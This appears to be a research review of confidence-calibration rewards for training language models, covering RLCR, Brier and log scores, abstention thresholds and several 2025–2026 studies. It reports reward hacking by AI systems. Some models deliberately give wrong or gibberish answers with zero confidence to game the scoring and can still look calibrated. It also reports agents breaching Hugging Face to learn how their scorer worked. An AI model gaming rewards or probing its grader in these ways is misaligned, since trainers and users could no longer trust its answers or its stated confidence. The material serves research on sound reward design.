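Some guessing about what people want is part of a programmer's job, and a model that learns common conventions becomes more useful. Guessing becomes a problem when the grader rewards choices that have nothing to do with the quality of the work. Jiang and colleagues included an extreme version of this in some of their training runs, where visible tests required a deliberately wrong result, so a correct program could never pass. With a weak penalty, a program that cheated still kept more than half of its reward, so cheating remained the best option on those problems. The ambiguous problems in EvilGenie were a milder case.

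The more the reward depends on unstated details, the more an agent gains by learning about the grader instead of the task. METR reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

Test authors can reduce the problem by checking the tests themselves. Yang and colleagues derive each Zero2Repo task from an existing open-source project. They state every name and interface that the tests rely on, and rewrite the project's tests so that they don't depend on its internal details. They require a reference solution to pass every hidden test, and programs with deliberate defects or forbidden shortcuts to fail. A task with any problem goes back for revision, which took up to four rounds.

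The defective programs show whether the tests catch mistakes, and the reference solution shows that at least one correct program can pass. Neither shows that a different correct program would pass. The reference solution comes from the same project as the tests, so if the project's developers made an arbitrary choice that the description leaves out, the solution and the tests are both likely to contain it. Someone would have to write a second solution from the description alone to catch this.

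## Which rewards make honest confidence the best policy?

Under submission limits, penalties on test runs and hidden tests, a policy that can only guess still gets the most reward by submitting an answer, and it gets no extra reward for marking that answer as a guess.

A trainer can give a model a reason to state its confidence honestly by scoring that confidence. But under some scoring rules that look reasonable, the model gets the most reward by answering questions wrong on purpose.

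### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The policy gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is the usual correctness reward minus the Brier score:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so at confidence q, a right answer gets a reward of 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one gets −q². At a confidence of 0.9, these rewards are 0.99 and −0.81. At 0.3, they are 0.51 and −0.09.

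If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is:

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

In the last form, the stated confidence appears only in (q − p)², which is 0 when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. Honest confidence is therefore best, and it gives an average reward of p². Since p² grows with p, a policy choosing between several candidate answers should submit the one most likely to be correct. With honest confidence, the average reward is 0.25 for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. Claiming to be certain of the 30% answer would lower its average to −0.40.

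A finished answer is already right or wrong, so p reflects the information the policy has about it. Among all answers that look equally good given that information, p is the share that are right.

### Getting it wrong on purpose

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score in 1950 to check weather forecasts that give probabilities. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance has no control over whether it rains, but a language model writes the answer it is rating. It can therefore get a perfect Brier score by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0.

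If the Brier score were the whole reward, a policy that is right with probability p and honestly reports that probability as its confidence would average −p × (1 − p). Even a policy that is right 90% of the time would average −0.09, and it could raise that to 0 by always giving wrong answers with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

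RLCR avoids this because the correctness reward is just large enough to make trying worthwhile. Doubling the Brier term is enough to break it:

reward = correctness − 2 × (q − correctness)²

An honest q is still the best choice, but its average reward is now 2p² − p, which is negative when p is between 0 and 0.5. At p = 0.3 the average is 2 × 0.09 − 0.3 = −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0. An honest attempt at this question earns only 0.02 if it is right and loses 0.18 if it is wrong. In a GRPO group where some responses attempt the question and others write "unknown" with confidence 0, the ones that give up will usually score above the group average, so training will reinforce giving up.

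The average reward for reporting confidence honestly is lowest at p = 0.25. A policy that is right 30% or 40% of the time would gain from a small improvement, but it would immediately gain more by giving up.

Log loss, another common score for probabilities, causes more trouble. Added to the correctness reward, it gives 1 + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The honest average is:

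p + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

This is −0.31 at p = 0.3 and stays negative until p reaches about 0.65, so a policy that would be right 60% of the time still gets more reward by giving up.

The logarithmic score penalizes right answers given with low confidence. A policy that honestly states a confidence of 0.01 and is right gets 1 + ln 0.01, or about −3.6. Damani and colleagues show that no fixed reward for correctness can always offset this penalty, because it grows without limit as the confidence approaches 0. A larger correctness reward only lowers the confidence below which giving up is better.

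The trainer can set a lowest confidence that the policy may state. Tan and colleagues used 1/202, and multiplied the log terms by about 0.19 in one of their rewards. A right answer at the lowest confidence then earns 0 and a wrong one earns slightly less, so the policy no longer gains by making deliberate errors. Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill described a truncated logarithmic score in 1966.

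Confidence reward hacking could be hard to notice. A policy has a reason to give up only on questions it is unlikely to answer correctly, so its overall accuracy may keep rising as it improves on the others. Tan and colleagues also point out that it can answer properly on some attempts and write gibberish on the rest. If it then states a confidence that matches the lower success rate, it would look perfectly calibrated.

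### Conditions for a safe reward

Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting people's probabilities helps explain why the doubled score fails. In the Savage representation, a score that makes honesty optimal corresponds to an upward-bending curve that shows the average reward for honestly stating each p. If the policy states a confidence q, its average reward lies on the straight line that touches the curve at q. That line is below the curve everywhere else, so the policy does best by stating its true p.

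If a model reports its confidence honestly and has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p² under RLCR and 2p² − p under the doubled Brier score. Both curves bend upward, which is enough to make honest confidence the best policy. To reward effort as well, the curve has to rise all the way from p = 0, but the doubled Brier curve falls until p = 1/4.

Shuford and his co-authors had worked out the general form of scores that reward honesty, and they also considered a fixed bonus for naming the right answer among several options. Tan and colleagues work out the case of a single answer, where the bonus may depend on the stated confidence. They write f(q) for the reward for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, and ask three things of a non-hackable scheme:

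- Higher confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
- Stating the true chance of being right gives the highest average reward.
- That highest average goes up as the chance of being right goes up.

The first requirement turns out to follow from the second. In symbols, with f′ and g′ for the slopes of f and g, the conditions are:

q × f′(q) + (1 − q) × g′(q) = 0 for every q between 0 and 1

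f′(q) ≥ 0 for every q between 0 and 1

f(0) ≥ g(0)

(Tan and colleagues write the first two as f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q ≤ 0, which is equivalent. If f or g has no value at 0, the last condition applies to its limit.)

The first line means that a policy whose true chance of being right is q can't gain by stating a confidence slightly above or below q. If it states a slightly higher confidence, it gains f′(q) per unit of added confidence when it is right and loses |g′(q)| per unit when it is wrong, and the two cancel on average.

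The last line is the test for deliberate errors. When the first condition holds, the slope of the honest average at p is f(p) − g(p), the difference in reward between a right answer and a wrong one. This difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at a confidence of 0, it does so at every confidence.

This makes rewards easy to check. In the table, a deliberate wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 in every row:

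| Reward | If right | If wrong | Honest average, p = 0.3 | Honest average, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Brier score only | −(1 − q)² | −q² | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| RLCR with doubled Brier term | 1 − 2(1 − q)² | −2q² | −0.12 | 0.28 |
| Correctness plus log score | 1 + ln q | ln(1 − q) | −0.31 | 0.09 |

A right answer given with a confidence of 0 earns −1 under both the Brier score alone and the doubled version, and the log reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches 0, so all three fail. Correctness alone passes, but only weakly, because f and g are flat. Every stated confidence earns the same, so honesty has no advantage. If f′(q) is above 0 for every q, honesty is the only best choice.

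RLCR only just passes the test. At a confidence of 0, its rewards for right and wrong answers are both 0, so multiplying the Brier term by any number greater than 1 would make it fail.

Policies usually state confidence in fixed steps, such as whole percentages. Tan and colleagues show that this does little harm. The best choice is one of the two permitted values on either side of p, or the nearest permitted value if p lies outside the permitted range.

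### A penalty with a threshold

Examiners have long discouraged guessing in a simpler way, by taking off marks for wrong answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) want people who test language models to do the same. Their earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), compared these models to students guessing on a hard exam.

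"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that most popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an equally able one that admits uncertainty. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

Kalai and colleagues pick a threshold t and score each response like this:

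1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer

If a policy has probability p of being right, answering gives it an average reward of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is above t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. At t = 0.5, a policy that is right 30% of the time would average −0.40 by answering, so it should abstain.

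They also want the question to state the penalty, because a good threshold depends on how much harm an error would do. A wrong guess at an acronym matters less than a wrong load limit for an elevator. If the penalty is stated, a model can guess freely when it is zero and hold back when it is not.

Kalai and colleagues told four frontier models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero on SimpleQA, worse than if they had never answered. They did better when they answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. A model that is told the penalty may still misjudge its chance of being right, so a reward that makes honest confidence the best policy doesn't guarantee that the model can produce it.

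### From one threshold to all of them

A fixed threshold shows only whether the policy's confidence is above or below it. A reward for stated confidence can work like many such quizzes at once. Suppose there are five, with thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The policy gives one answer and one confidence q, and is entered in every quiz with a threshold below q. Its reward is the average over all five quizzes.

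If the model states a confidence of 0.6, it enters the first three quizzes. A right answer then scores 3/5, or 0.60, and a wrong answer loses (0.11 + 0.43 + 1)/5, or about 0.31.

If the policy's true chance of being right is 0.6, its expected score is positive in each of those three quizzes and would be negative in the other two. Claiming 0.8 would enter it in a quiz with a negative expected score, and claiming 0.4 would keep it out of one with a positive expected score. Deliberate errors don't help, because entering any quiz with a wrong answer scores less than the 0 the policy would get by staying out.

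With a continuous range of thresholds, and a weight w(t) for how much each one counts, the rewards become:

f(q) = ∫₀^q w(t) dt

g(q) = −∫₀^q w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives f(q) = 2q − q² = 1 − (1 − q)² and g(q) = −q², which is the RLCR reward. RLCR is therefore equivalent to giving the policy Kalai and colleagues' quiz at every threshold, with low thresholds weighted more heavily than high ones.

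Two teams, led by Jiayun Wu and Sean Wu, built confidence rewards by averaging over thresholds before Tan and colleagues did. Tan and colleagues also proved that every non-hackable scheme is such an average plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, with the amount for a right answer at least as large as the amount for a wrong one. A reward for correctness alone has no threshold part, only a fixed bonus of 1 for a right answer.

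The doubled Brier reward breaks that rule. It equals twice the RLCR reward, minus a penalty of 1 for each right answer, so a policy might get more reward by being wrong.

The weights also determine whether overconfidence or underconfidence lowers the policy's expected reward more. RLCR penalizes both equally, so a policy that is right 70% of the time loses 0.04 in expected reward whether it states a confidence of 0.9 or 0.5. If every threshold has the same weight, the reward for stating confidence q is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The same policy then loses about 0.13 by stating 0.9 and about 0.05 by stating 0.5. This reward suits a trainer who worries most about overconfidence, and it is non-hackable even though the penalty for a confident error has no limit. An unlimited penalty is harmful when it applies to right answers given with low confidence, as it does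 with the log score.

### When declining is the better answer

Answering "unknown" with a confidence of 0 can be reasonable. At p = 0.3, declining is the best choice under both the doubled Brier reward and Kalai and colleagues' quiz with t = 0.5, and some users would prefer that to a doubtful answer. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model should decline such a question or attempt it with low confidence.

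One reason to prefer the attempt during training is that a calibrated confidence score lets each user apply their own threshold afterwards. Someone who needs 90% certainty can discard an answer that falls below that, while someone who only wants a lead can still follow it up.

The other reason is that p isn't fixed. A policy may have a 10% chance of answering a hard question correctly now and a 60% chance after more practice. Damani and colleagues suggest that a policy that has learned to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them and so never learn to solve them. This resembles the tool avoidance that can result from penalizing tool calls too early.

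RLCR encourages a policy to keep trying as long as attempts carry no other penalty. If a trainer also penalizes long reasoning or test runs, giving up can become the best choice again. Suppose a serious attempt carries a penalty of 0.05 and succeeds with probability p. Under plain correctness, the attempt is worth making when p is above 0.05. Under RLCR, p² has to be above 0.05, so p must be above about 0.22.

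Halving the Brier term would provide some margin. The policy would then receive a fixed 0.5 for a right answer plus half the RLCR reward. With a penalty of 0.05 per attempt, an attempt would be worthwhile once p was above about 0.09, but the penalty for misstating confidence would also be halved.

### Which improvements pay more

RLCR also changes how much the policy gains from better answers. The slope of p² is 2p, while plain correctness has a slope of 1 everywhere. RLCR therefore pays less for a small improvement when p is below 0.5, and more when it is above:

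| Improvement in the chance of being right | Gain under correctness only | Gain under RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 40% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 30% → 70% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% → 90% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The middle row shows the guesser and the solver from the discussion of submission limits. RLCR gives solving no larger an advantage over guessing than a limit of one submission already did.

On hard questions, RLCR rewards careful reasoning less than plain correctness does. Suppose careful reasoning raises the chance of success from 10% to 40% but incurs a length penalty of 0.25. It then increases the total reward under plain correctness but reduces it under RLCR, where the policy does better by guessing quickly and honestly reporting a confidence of 0.1. On easier questions, RLCR gives more reward than plain correctness for making a probable answer nearly certain, which is often where careful checking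 helps most.

These comparisons between questions assume that the training update keeps the rewards on their original scale. GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, which would partly undo the differences, but Damani and colleagues leave that step out, as do Tan and colleagues.

### Paying for a check that fixes nothing

RLCR does reward a policy for checking its answers even when it can't fix them, a habit the other three designs can easily leave unrewarded. Suppose a policy is right on 30% of a set of questions and can't improve on that. Under plain correctness, checking gains it nothing. Under RLCR, if it states a confidence of 0.3 every time, its average reward is 0.09. If its own reliable check shows which answers are right, it can state 1 for those and 0 for the rest, which raises the average by 0.21 to 0.30 without correcting any answers.

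A partial check also helps, though less than a full one. The policy in the earlier calibration example, which gave a confidence of 0.6 on 40 answers and 0.1 on the other 60, would average 0.15.

Trusting a bad check, by contrast, sharply lowers the reward. If a check as flawed as the solver test by Surge AI's untrained model led a policy to state 0.9 for answers that are right 30% of the time, its average reward would fall from 0.09 to −0.27. RLCR therefore gives a policy an incentive to develop checks that work without an oracle and to learn how far it can rely on them, which is close to what a trainer worried about guess-and-check would want.

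But the reward depends only on how well the stated confidence predicts the result, and a policy can predict the result without checking its answers. For example, it could reach the same average of 0.15 by identifying 40 of the questions as an easy type and stating 0.6 for all of them.

### The honest guesser

A policy that guesses on every question and honestly states a confidence of 0.3, like the perfectly calibrated one in the earlier example, can't earn more under RLCR unless it finds better answers or learns which of its guesses are good. Its guesses earn 0.09 on average, down from 0.30 under plain correctness but still more than the 0 it would get for declining.

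RLCR thus makes guessing visible and reduces its expected reward without forbidding it. This visibility is very useful to users, who can look elsewhere when an answer is marked 0.3. To stop the policy from giving such answers, a trainer can use Kalai and colleagues' penalty with a threshold above 0.3.

However, no threshold separates guessers from solvers in general. As with a single submission, a policy that applies a rule of thumb earns as much as an equally accurate one that derives its answers. If both honestly state 0.7, they also pass or fail every threshold together. The user sees the same number in both cases and would have to read the reasoning to tell whether the answer was derived.

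## What happens when models are trained on confidence rewards?

RLCR has worked well on questions like those the model trained on and less well on others. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions based on HotpotQA, once with a plain correctness reward and once with RLCR. Each question came with eight paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence.

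| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The figures for correctness-only training exactly match those of a model that is right 63% of the time and always reports 100% confidence. RLCR removed nearly all of this overconfidence and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

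Much of that improvement doesn't require telling right answers from wrong ones. A model with RLCR's accuracy that gave a confidence of 0.62 for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.24, which would achieve most of the drop from 0.37 to 0.21. RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 shows that its confidence does partly separate right answers from wrong ones. But the probabilities that the correctness-only model assigned to its answer tokens gave a slightly better AUROC, 0.72, so that model already contained this information but didn't output it.

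On mathematics, the separate classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR and 0.47 for the correctness-only model. The classifier is a second language model that learns to predict whether the first one's answers are right, so using it means running two models. RLCR had the same calibration error as the classifier, 0.10, compared with 0.26 under correctness-only training, and accuracy was almost the same with either reward (72.7% and 72.9%).

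Damani and colleagues also tried a short round of fine-tuning before RLCR, using 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 analyzed the uncertainty in a solution. This raised the AUROC on mathematics to 0.78, but accuracy on other kinds of questions fell to 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after training that rewarded only correctness.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

The HotpotQA models also answered questions from six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics. RLCR had an average calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for correctness-only training and 0.40 for the untrained model. Its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the classifier. RLCR generalized better than the alternatives, but an error of 0.21 is still large. A model that gave 77% confidence for every answer and was right 56% of the time would have the same error.

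Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each different answer. If only one answer can be right, the total should be no more than 1, so a model shouldn't be 70% confident in each of two incompatible answers. RLCR's totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than the correctness-only model's.

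Before stating its confidence, the RLCR model writes an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. When the researchers told the trained model to skip this step, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, while its average output shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Asking the correctness-only model to write such an analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore mattered much more than the written analysis. (They didn't train a version without the analysis, so writing it may have helped the model learn.)

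### Models that learned to give up

Tan and colleagues observed the confidence reward hacking that their theory predicts. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier score or the log score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. On easy BigMath problems, both versions got fewer than one answer in a thousand right, while training on correctness alone reached 95% accuracy.

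Mixed rewards produced a more selective failure. These are the accuracies on a version of HotpotQA in which the researchers had removed two of the source texts at random, making a question harder if a removed text was relevant:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
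| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the Brier term doubled, the model gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions and 54% fewer on hard ones than with correctness-only training. This fits the theory, since giving up has a higher expected reward than answering only on questions the model would probably get wrong. Under the log mixture, this is true of more questions, and the model gave up far more often. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

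The theory is less good at predicting which datasets will lead to lower accuracy. On DeepMath, a set of difficult math problems, both hackable mixtures reduced accuracy to nearly zero, even on the easy problems that correctness-only training solved 53% of the time. On BigMath, the doubled Brier term barely reduced accuracy, even on hard problems (31.9%, compared with 32.3%), so testing that reward only on BigMath would have made it look safe.

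Tan and colleagues don't explain this difference. A model may have to try giving up before training can reinforce it, much as the Countdown-Code models had to try cheating. If it tries this early in training, while it still gets most problems wrong, it could learn to give up on easy problems too.

Non-hackable rewards mostly kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. The log mixture with a lowest permitted confidence also showed no sign of hacking. But one non-hackable reward, the one that weights every abstention threshold equally, went badly wrong on DeepMath. Tan and colleagues call it the Brier-log hybrid:

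| Reward | DeepMath, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| RLCR | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 33.1% | 22.6% | 29.2% |

The loss can't be the result of deliberate errors being the optimal strategy, because an honest attempt always earns more under the hybrid. It also wasn't concentrated on the hard problems. A weak incentive to improve may be part of the reason. At a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.05 under the hybrid, compared with 0.09 under RLCR and 0.30 under plain correctness. The hybrid also has no limit on its penalty for a confident error, so a few such errors could dominate an update. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

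### Why the route to the optimum matters

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that any reward that combines accuracy with calibration can be hard to train on, even when it has the right optimum.

Their argument is about gradients. The gradient of accuracy is the direction in which a small change to the model's weights raises accuracy fastest, and calibration has a gradient too. They consider a model that is overconfident on a question, meaning that its average confidence c is higher than its chance of being right. They also assume that its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. The two gradients then have this inner product, which is a measure of how far they agree:

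inner product = −(slope of the calibration error as c rises) × (covariance of correctness and confidence)

In an overconfident model, raising c increases the calibration error, so the slope is positive. The covariance is positive by assumption. The inner product is therefore negative, so the two gradients partly oppose each other.

Suppose a model is right half the time and states a confidence of 0.9 when right and 0.7 when wrong, so its average confidence is 0.8. It can lower this average by stating less confidence in the same answers, or by giving more wrong answers, since those come with lower confidence. If 10% of all its responses changed from right to wrong, its average confidence would fall to 0.78, but its accuracy would fall to 40%.

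In this example, the change makes calibration worse because accuracy falls by more than confidence does. The proof leaves out this effect because it holds accuracy fixed when computing the calibration gradient. It therefore establishes a conflict between raising accuracy and lowering average confidence, not a general conflict between accuracy and calibration.

RLCR also has some built-in protection, since it never rewards a wrong answer more than a right one. Interference is more likely to come from a group of attempts that are all wrong. With a plain correctness reward, the policy learns nothing from such a group. Under RLCR, a wrong answer stated with a confidence of 0.2 earns −0.04 and one stated with 0.9 earns −0.81, so training reinforces the less confident response. This improves the stated confidence, but it also reinforces all the mistaken reasoning in that response.

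All of this is consistent with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which identifies the answer and confidence that get the highest reward under RLCR but doesn't guarantee that a training run will find them. The gradient result applies only to individual steps taken while the model is overconfident.

### How much accuracy RLCR costs

Four teams have compared RLCR with correctness-only training. One of them is Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, who propose an extension of RLCR. These are accuracies on the kind of task each model trained on:

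| Comparison | Correctness only | RLCR | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | −0.9 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | −0.2 |
| Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | −0.7 |
| Ma, Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, maths | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |
| Ma, Wen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, code | 51.4% | 48.2% | −3.2 |
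| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 56.9% | 54.8% | −2.0 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B, maths | 66.6% | 66.0% | −0.6 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, maths | 59.5% | 52.1% | −7.4 |

RLCR was less accurate in all eight comparisons, so it probably does reduce accuracy, though usually only slightly. The largest differences come from teams proposing a replacement for RLCR, while its inventors found some of the smallest.

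Part of the loss of accuracy may come from having to state a confidence at all. When Ma, Wen and colleagues asked their correctness-only model to state its confidence, its accuracy on mathematics fell from 60.4% to 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR's.

The training method could also matter. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If that step is kept, small differences in confidence within a group of wrong answers can affect the model's reasoning as strongly as correctness does, for the same reason that a tiny penalty on tool calls can have a large effect.

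On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR sometimes does better than correctness-only training. Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on other kinds of questions, where it averaged 51.0% with RLCR and 47.2% with correctness-only training. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR did 2.3 points better after training on HotpotQA, but 1.6 points worse after training on mathematics.

### Separate credit for reasoning and confidence

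Ma, Wen and colleagues try to prevent interference with a method called DCPO, which divides each response into two parts. Correctness alone determines the update for the reasoning and the answer. The update for the stated confidence depends on how close it comes to a target:

confidence reward = −|stated confidence − target|

target = λ × (share of the group that is right) + (1 − λ) × (1 if this answer is right, 0 if wrong)

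The share of correct answers in the group is a steadier signal than the result of one answer, but it is the same for every attempt at a question. The second part of the target lets the model learn to tell good attempts from bad ones.

On five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO had an accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. On three coding benchmarks, it matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and was slightly better calibrated than RLCR on each.

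When Ma, Wen and colleagues combined the objectives, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the calibration error doubled to 0.258. This is the best evidence that separating them helps. But accuracy also fell, to 58.7%, when they kept the separation and removed only the group's share from the confidence target. Changing that target can affect the reasoning even when the reasoning and the confidence get separate credit, perhaps because both depend on the same weights.

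Tan and colleagues point out that DCPO's reward doesn't make honest confidence the best policy. Suppose λ is 0.5 and 30% of a group's answers are right. The target confidence is then 0.65 for a right answer and 0.15 for a wrong one. A model that knows its answer is right gets the most reward by stating 0.65, while a model that can't tell does best by stating 0.15, the more common target. DCPO was well calibrated in the tests, but its formula doesn't guarantee this.

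### Confidence in the reasoning

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and RLCR then gives it the most reward for being certain. Lee and Lee try to address this by asking for two numbers, one for the model's confidence in its answer and one for its confidence in its reasoning. They subtract a penalty from the RLCR reward:

penalty for a right answer = a × (answer confidence − reasoning confidence)²

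penalty for a wrong answer = b × (reasoning confidence)²

The researchers set the weights a and b. The reward for a right answer is highest when the model has high confidence in both the answer and the reasoning, and a wrong answer gets a larger penalty if the model had high confidence in its reasoning.

This recovered some of the accuracy lost under RLCR. The distilled Llama model reached 56.7% on mathematics, up from 52.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 56.5%, just below its score with correctness-only training.

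Calibration also improved, but some of that may come from a general push toward lower confidence. If both weights were 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn the most reward by stating 0.4 for its answer and 0.2 for its reasoning. Any such push helps an overconfident model. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error was 0.16, down from 0.20 under RLCR, but its AUROC stayed at 0.54, so its confidence was lower but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. That separation did improve for Qwen3-8B, whose AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.76 to 0.83.

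The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound. If a flawed argument leads to the right answer, the model gets the highest reward by claiming full confidence in that argument. Lee and Lee used another language model to judge the reasoning and found that the trained model's confidence in its reasoning had become better calibrated, but they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

### Several answers with a probability for each

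When the evidence supports more than one answer, a model could list them all. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score over the three. This is a kind of open guess-and-check, in which the model proposes and rates candidates, and leaves the final check to the user.

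On HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, a model trained to list three answers in one response included the right one 27% of the time. Three separate responses from an ordinary RLCR model included it 22% of the time and used almost three times as much text. But on a medical dataset, the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give one diagnosis.

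Calibration got worse on the HotpotQA questions, with an error of 0.31 for the top answer, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 1, as though one of the answers had to be right, when usually none of them was. A calibrated model would have left most of the probability for answers it hadn't listed. Doing so would have earned a higher reward, but the model didn't learn to do it during training.

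Their coding results also raise doubts about RLCR itself. On short programming tasks, the ordinary RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.53, barely better than the 0.56 of a model trained only for correctness. The version with three answers reduced the error to 0.37, which is still very poor.

### Rewards for abstaining

Trainers can also let a model decline to answer instead of stating its confidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), by Mohamadi, Wang and Li, turns Kalai and colleagues' quiz into a training reward. The researchers trained models on logic puzzles with different penalties for wrong answers, and the models trained with higher penalties abstained more.

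*TruthRL* (2025) applies the same idea to factual questions, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold at 50%. It reports fewer false answers than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

However, GRPO can distort the threshold because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division makes the push toward abstaining as strong for a tiny penalty as for a large one. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of solving a problem, and the penalty is small enough that trying is worthwhile. If half of the attempts in each group of eight abstain, about 96% of groups will contain no right answer, and all of those will push the policy toward abstaining. Leaving out the division reduces this distortion.

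An abstention reward also trains a model to use only one confidence threshold, so a model trained with a penalty of 1 for wrong answers still guesses too often for someone who needs 90% certainty.

### Models that grade their own proofs

Confidence is harder to score when a task has no answer key, as with most mathematical proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a report by DeepSeek, describes a model that writes a proof and then grades it. A separate judge model scores each proof 0, 0.5 or 1. For a response in the required format, the reward is:

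reward = 0.76 × (judge's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (score for the self-assessment)

The self-assessment scores well if the model's own grade is close to the judge's and a further check finds that the flaws it describes are real. A worthless proof can therefore earn up to 0.24 if the model grades it 0, but it earns nothing if the model claims it is perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

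A model gains nothing by writing deliberately bad proofs under this reward. Suppose a serious attempt has a chance p of producing a perfect proof and otherwise produces a worthless one. Even if the model always grades itself 0, with a sound description of any flaws, it averages at least 0.24 × (1 − p) + 0.76 × p. Whenever p is above 0, this is more than the 0.24 it would get for a deliberately worthless proof.

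Unlike RLCR's reward, this one depends on the reasons the model gives. To get the full self-assessment score on a flawed proof, the model has to find the flaw, not just state a low grade because the problem is hard. This creates an incentive to repair the proof before submitting it. However, another model determines what counts as a flaw, so the policy may learn to satisfy that judge instead of writing sound proofs.

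DeepSeek reports a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. The system used a great deal of computation to write and check proofs, so the score doesn't show how much the self-grading reward contributed.

### Agents that predict their own failure

An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, with every action, how likely its current attempt was to succeed. The reward combines success with a score for these confidences, the Brier score in the basic version.

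The main test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The agent made six attempts at each task during training. Hathidara trained four versions, which differed in how they weighted successes and failures and how they encouraged the agent to vary its confidence:

| Measure | Before training | After training, range over four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 20% | 19–20% |
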